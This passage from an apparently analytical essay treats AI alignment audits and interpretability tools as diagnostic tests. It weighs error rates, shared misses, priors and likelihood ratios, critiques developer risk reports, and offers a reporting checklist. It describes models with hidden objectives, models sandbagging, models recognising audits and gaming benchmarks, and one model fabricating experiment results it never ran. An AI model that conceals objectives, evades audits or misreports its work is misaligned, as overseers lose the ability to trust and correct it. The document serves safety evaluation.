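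**Dependence measured on planted cases.** Evaluators know the true status of planted cases, so they can count how often two methods miss the same ones. They can then use the resulting covariance when analysing natural cases. This avoids estimating the covariance and the error rates from the same agreement data, but the sample of planted cases may be small. If two methods both miss 19 of 100 planted cases, the true rate of shared misses could be anywhere from about 12 to 28 per cent, even if the cases are independent.

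The covariance may also differ between planted and natural cases. If researchers plant only blatant behaviours, difficulty will vary little and the methods will seem to share fewer errors than they would on natural cases. Traces of narrow training could have the opposite effect, because several methods may succeed or fail together depending on how strong the traces are. It would be sensible to repeat the analysis with the covariance set to zero, to the measured value and to a much larger value.

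### Whether interpretability adds a different signal

One argument for using interpretability in safety work is that even a fairly unreliable method could catch some of what behavioural tests miss, if it makes different mistakes from those tests. Behavioural tests might all miss a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it.

The coding example shows how large this benefit could be. The monitor misses 600 of the 2,000 false reports. The probe catches 420 of those 600 because its errors are independent of the monitor's. A second text monitor would catch only 220 if it were as accurate as the probe but shared errors with the first monitor to the same extent as the oracle does with the probe.

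An interpretability method adds information to behavioural tests if, among the cases those tests classify as negative, it flags those with the condition more often than those without it. A low correlation between the methods' errors does not guarantee this. A coin toss, for example, makes errors that are uncorrelated with any other test's but adds no information.

AuditBench gives some reason for caution. Adding Petri's results to chat lowered the investigator's successes on the animal welfare behaviour from 60 to 37 of 64 runs, but raised them on deference to mistaken users from 17 to 41 of 64. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the total only moved from 77 to 78 of 128 runs.

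If runs on the same behaviour are independent, two audits with chat alone would find a behaviour at least once 73 per cent of the time, averaged over these two behaviours. One audit with chat alone and one with Petri's results would do so 85 per cent of the time. Neither kind of audit uses the model's internals, so evaluators can also get a less correlated signal by choosing a different behavioural test. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours because the contrast was striking, so the gain would probably be smaller on average.

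The interpretability tools in AuditBench helped least on the models trained more strongly against disclosure, although this argument depends most on the tools helping when models conceal something. But the investigator could chat with the model in every run, so the results don't show what the tools would find on their own. AuditBench also included no audits of clean models, so we can't compare the tools' false alarms.

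A proper test of the argument would need planted cases and matched clean controls. Three groups of investigators would examine all of them without seeing each other's results, one using an existing behavioural test, one an interpretability method and one a second behavioural test. Evaluators would then combine the existing test with each of the other two, set the thresholds so that both combinations flag the same share of clean controls, and compare how many planted cases each combination detects.

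The argument would gain support if adding interpretability to the existing test caught clearly more cases than adding a second behavioural test, especially among models trained to behave well under testing. The fewer cases the existing test misses, the less precise this comparison would be. If it missed only ten, and interpretability caught four of them while the second behavioural test caught two, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it missed 100 independent cases, and interpretability caught 40 while the second behavioural test caught 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Finding 100 independent missed cases would take far more than AuditBench's 14 behaviours.

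## Turning the results into evidence for a safety claim

Three conclusions are easy to confuse when reporting an audit's results: "we found a problem", "we looked and found none" and "there is none". They depend on different error rates, so an audit that supports one may provide little evidence for the others.

### What each conclusion depends on

The strength of the claim "we found a problem" depends mainly on the method's specificity. In an invented example, a model has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden objective before testing, and a method has 70 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. If the method flags the model, the chance rises to 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.095), or 27 per cent, so the flag is still more likely to be false than true. A second flag from a method with the same error rates raises the chance to 72 per cent if the two methods' errors are independent, but only to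 44 per cent if they share errors as much as the probe and oracle did in the coding example.

A positive result gives people something specific to investigate. If a method suggests that a coding agent invents its test results, an engineer can read the logs and base the conclusion on them instead of on the method.

"We looked and found none" is true of any audit that finds nothing, however bad its methods. The statement's value as evidence depends on how sensitive the methods are to naturally occurring cases and how often they miss the same cases. A negative result gives an engineer nothing to follow up, so the methods' error rates matter much more than they do for a positive result.

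Saying that a model has no hidden objective is a far stronger claim. Suppose the chance that it has one is 5 per cent before testing. For a pass to lower that chance to 0.1 per cent, a test that clears 90 per cent of clean models could miss at most 1.7 per cent of models with a hidden objective. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, evaluators would need 174 independent planted cases without a single miss, and AuditBench has 14 behaviours. They would still have to argue that natural objectives are as easy to find as planted ones.

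### Working through a clean result

Suppose two methods, each with 70 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity on planted models, both report nothing. Let p be the prior, which is the chance of a hidden objective before testing. Let m be the share of models with an objective that both methods miss, and c the share of clean models that both clear. Then

chance of a hidden objective after testing = p × m ÷ [p × m + (1 − p) × c].

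With p = 0.05, three sets of assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | m | c | Calculation | Chance after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.7695) | 0.6% |
| Shared errors, with covariances of 0.10 and 0.03 | 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 | 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84 | 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.7980) | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity of only 0.35 on natural models, and methods that always agree | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.0325 ÷ (0.0325 + 0.8550) | 3.7% |

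The last row lowers the methods' sensitivity and also drops the assumption that their errors are independent. If the methods always agreed but kept their 70 per cent sensitivity, the chance would be 1.7 per cent. If their sensitivity fell to 35 per cent but their errors stayed independent, it would be 2.7 per cent. Sensitivity to natural cases is therefore the assumption about the methods that matters most in this example, and the one evaluators know least about. At a sensitivity of 10 per cent, which equals the false positive rate, the clean results would leave the chance at 5 per cent.

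The differences could change a decision about release. A developer who had decided to delay if the chance exceeded 2 per cent would release the model under the first two sets of assumptions and delay under the third. The audit results are the same in all three cases, and testing more planted models would not show which assumptions hold for natural ones.

### A prior with no frequency behind it

A doctor can often base a prior on how many earlier patients with the same symptoms had the disease. Nobody can do this for hidden objectives that arise in ordinary training, because there is no set of past models whose true status is known. The 5 per cent in the example is a degree of belief, and informed people could reasonably choose very different figures.

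| Prior | Independent errors | Shared errors | Low natural sensitivity, methods that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 15.3% |

Someone who starts at 20 per cent and trusts the methods completely ends up more worried than someone who starts at 1 per cent and hardly trusts them.

Evaluators can keep this disagreement separate from their results by reporting a likelihood ratio, which is m ÷ c for a pair of negative results. The ratio is 0.11, 0.23 and 0.72 under the three sets of assumptions. Readers can then multiply their own prior odds by the ratio. For example, a prior of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 0.11 gives odds of 0.11 to 19, a probability of about 0.6 per cent.

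Developers offer reasons for a low prior on misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour undetected is "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims. Three concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the training of the particular models, and these work much like a prior. The fourth concerns the alignment assessment, which works like a test result.

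None of the four claims is as strong as the conclusion. According to two of them, this kind of misalignment is "unlikely", and according to the other two it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent, which they may not be. Experience with earlier models supports a low prior only if those models were free of hidden misalignment. If developers judged them with similar assessments, the same blind spot could affect both the prior and the test. Long use of the earlier models without a serious incident would be better evidence, although a fault that rarely causes incidents could still go undetected.

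### When a model could learn to defeat the test

A virus can mutate so that a test stops detecting it, but it doesn't do so intentionally. A language model could recognise an audit, and training could also change the model in ways that hide a fault from the auditor's methods. In either case, researchers can't measure a method's sensitivity once and rely on that measurement later.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. In the example, a model that one method flags has a 27 per cent chance of a hidden objective. Suppose the developer retrains the model until the method no longer flags it, and that retraining removes the objective half the time and otherwise only stops the method from detecting it. The model then has a 13 per cent chance of a hidden objective, which is higher than before anyone tested it, despite the clean result. The clean result adds no information because the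 developer kept training until it appeared. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some methods out of training decisions and using them only for the final audit.

Models' ability to recognise an audit is already a practical concern. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. But all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to do so. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the models would never undermine safety work, which is a good example of limiting a claim to what the tests found.

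If a test flagged models with hidden objectives less often than clean models, a negative result would slightly raise the probability that a model has a hidden objective. With a sensitivity of 2 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, one negative result would raise that probability from 5 to 5.4 per cent. Interpretability methods might be less prone to this problem than behavioural tests, since a model may have less control over its activations than over its words. This is plausible, but evaluators would need planted models that can defeat a test to find out how far it is true.

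### How developers use interpretability evidence

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, Anthropic uses interpretability to check whether its behavioural tests can be trusted. Anthropic acknowledges that a clever enough model could fool the assessment by hiding its intentions or capabilities, and therefore looks for places where the model's internal representations differ from what the model wrote.

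The tool is a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and produces an explanation in words, much as an activation oracle does. A Claude-based investigator used it to help read transcripts. Claude then grouped the investigator's findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups. The card lists ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat that the model thinks important, falsely presenting an action as approved by the user, and knowingly breaking a rule while describing the action as routine. Anthropic judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

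In one coding session, the model had no way to run code. It rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs". The autoencoder's explanations at those tokens described a made-up account of an experiment. In another example, the model behaved well over many simulated months of conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The explanations described the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither the prompts nor the model's outputs had mentioned grading.

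The invented experiment is a problem, but the transcript alone reveals it to anyone who knows that the session had no code execution. The autoencoder adds the claim that the model represented its report as false, but the tool might have inferred this from the context, as other explainers have done. Sessions in which a model actually ran the simulation would make good negative controls. For the emotional support case, long conversations with real users would show how often the tool describes those as graded exercises too.

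The card reports no such controls and no sensitivity or specificity, and refers readers to a separate paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues for the tool. Anthropic ran the investigator only on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Most of these transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model, and all the activations came from that snapshot. This is a sensible way to study why a model misbehaved, but it can't show how much misbehaviour the monitoring missed, and it provides little evidence about whether the released model has a hidden objective.

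A separate check for sandbagging used no interpretability, but its sample better supports a claim of absence. Anthropic drew 500 random transcripts from biological and chemical evaluations of a version without safety training, and 300 from cyber evaluations of Mythos 5.1. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Given zero positives in the sample of 500, the share of such transcripts that would score higher is probably below 0.6 per cent. Sensitivity matters here too, because if the grader noticed only half of the sandbagging, the limit on actual sandbagging would be about 1.2 per cent.

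Earlier documents use interpretability in similar ways. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its analyses indicate the model knows that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how internal features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active while Mythos Preview, an older model, carried out forbidden actions. In both cases, the main finding is a visible bad action, and interpretability supplies a possible explanation of it.

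Risk reports need stronger evidence because they argue that hidden problems are unlikely. An earlier Anthropic risk report cites "exploratory" interpretability investigations as part of its support for the claim that a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. Such investigations can find problems, but without a fixed rule for what counts as a positive result, their miss rate is unknown.

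Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview also depended on the reliability of the assessment. According to Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, the argument was that a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview would probably have been detected. This is a claim about the assessment's sensitivity to naturally arising coherent misalignment, of which there are no confirmed cases.

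Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic (2026) issued corrections that show how easily such a report can overstate its scope. One clarified that red-teaming had tested a key component of the training monitor, not the whole system. Another narrowed some statements about risk from all future alignment failures to failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview. These corrections concern what was tested and what the result covers, both of which a reporting checklist would include.

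Anthropic publishes unusually detailed evidence of this kind, so its reports attract most of the criticism. By comparison, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1.

### What METR's reviews found

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would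 detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader can accept the conclusion and reject much of the evidence for it without contradiction. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model has a hidden objective multiplied by the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. If the second chance is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 1 in 170,000 under the most favourable assumptions in the worked example and 1 in 27,000 under the least favourable. Either may be acceptable. If a more capable model raised the second chance to 1 in 10, the risk would be about 1 in 1,700 under the most favourable assumptions and 1 in 270 under the least. The audit's error rates would then matter a great deal, even though the audit had not changed.

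Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that none of their conclusions changed.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict about a different risk. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own evaluations. It judged the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In a small survey, an error like that can make an inconclusive result look negative.

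### How much weight unvalidated evidence deserves

Sceptics argue that such evidence should carry very little weight. After reading the system card for Claude Opus 4, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, wondered whether a deceptive model would have produced the same observations. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the card should not change anyone's mind, however many tests it describes. nostalgebraist doubted that the model was dangerous, but mostly for reasons outside the card.

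Greater capability can make this objection stronger. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares Mythos to the cleverest candidate ever to sit the imperial Chinese civil service examination. That candidate would naturally write the best essays on Confucian ethics, and good marks would show that the candidate knew what the examiners wanted. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly worries that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. She also points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

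The opposing argument is that a method can be useful long before anyone has validated it thoroughly. Even a method with 35 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5 to 3.7 per cent when it finds nothing. If ten such methods with independent errors all found nothing, the probability would fall to 0.2 per cent. Lee and colleagues add that interpretability could reveal faulty reasoning behind an output that looks correct, but they require its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

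This arithmetic holds only if the methods do better than chance on natural cases and share few errors, and evaluators rarely know whether they do. If all ten always gave the same result, the chance would stay at 3.7 per cent. Using many weak methods also produces many false alarms. Even with independent errors, 65 per cent of clean models would be flagged by at least one of the ten. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

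It seems reasonable to use unvalidated methods freely to search for problems, but to give almost no weight to a search that finds none. A false lead takes up some of the investigators' time, and they can often check it by other means, but a false reassurance could lead a developer to release a dangerous model or cut back on other safeguards. Developers can therefore justify running an autoencoder on suspicious transcripts today, but they would need much better evidence of its sensitivity before they could justify removing a safeguard because the autoencoder found nothing.

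### A reporting list

Readers can weigh such evidence only if they know how the developer obtained it. The medical reporting standard STARD is a good starting point for reporting this, and STARD-BLCM extends it to studies that use Bayesian latent class models. Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, so that readers don't have to trust the investigators' judgement and can tell good evaluators from bad ones.

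The list below adapts both to interpretability and adds items for problems that medical tests don't usually have. The population needs particular care because a result can fail to generalise even within one model. Lee and colleagues describe a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
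| Claim | Whether the claim is that auditors found a problem, found none, or can rule one out, and which decision depends on it | Added |
| Target condition | Its definition, the unit of analysis, and what falls outside it | STARD |
| Population | The exact model and snapshot, the kinds of input, and how researchers selected cases, including whether another test had flagged them first | STARD |
| Index test | The tool, prompts, investigator and rule for a positive result, and whether researchers fixed the threshold beforehand | STARD |
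| Reference standard | How researchers established the true status, its known errors, and whether the people applying it had seen the index test's results | STARD |
| Controls | Results on random networks, clean models with matched training, positive controls and simple baselines | Added |
| Counts | The full two-by-two table, with missing and inconclusive results shown separately | STARD |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals, the number of independent cases, and the result for the worst group | STARD, extended |
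| Natural cases | The evidence that planted-case error rates apply to natural models, or a plausible range if there is none | Added |
| Shared errors | What the methods have in common, and the results under independent and strongly dependent errors | STARD-BLCM |
| Latent class model, if used | The model, why it is identifiable, the source of each prior, and the results under other reasonable priors | STARD-BLCM |
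| Weight of the evidence | The likelihood ratio, separate from the prior, and the final probability for several priors | Added |
| Exposure to the test | Whether the method's results influenced training, and whether the model could recognise the audit | Added |
| Predictions | What the finding implies about new inputs, written down before testing, and what result would refute it | Added, following Lee and colleagues |
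| Independence and access | The protocol, funding, data available to outsiders, redactions, and who could veto publication | STARD, extended |
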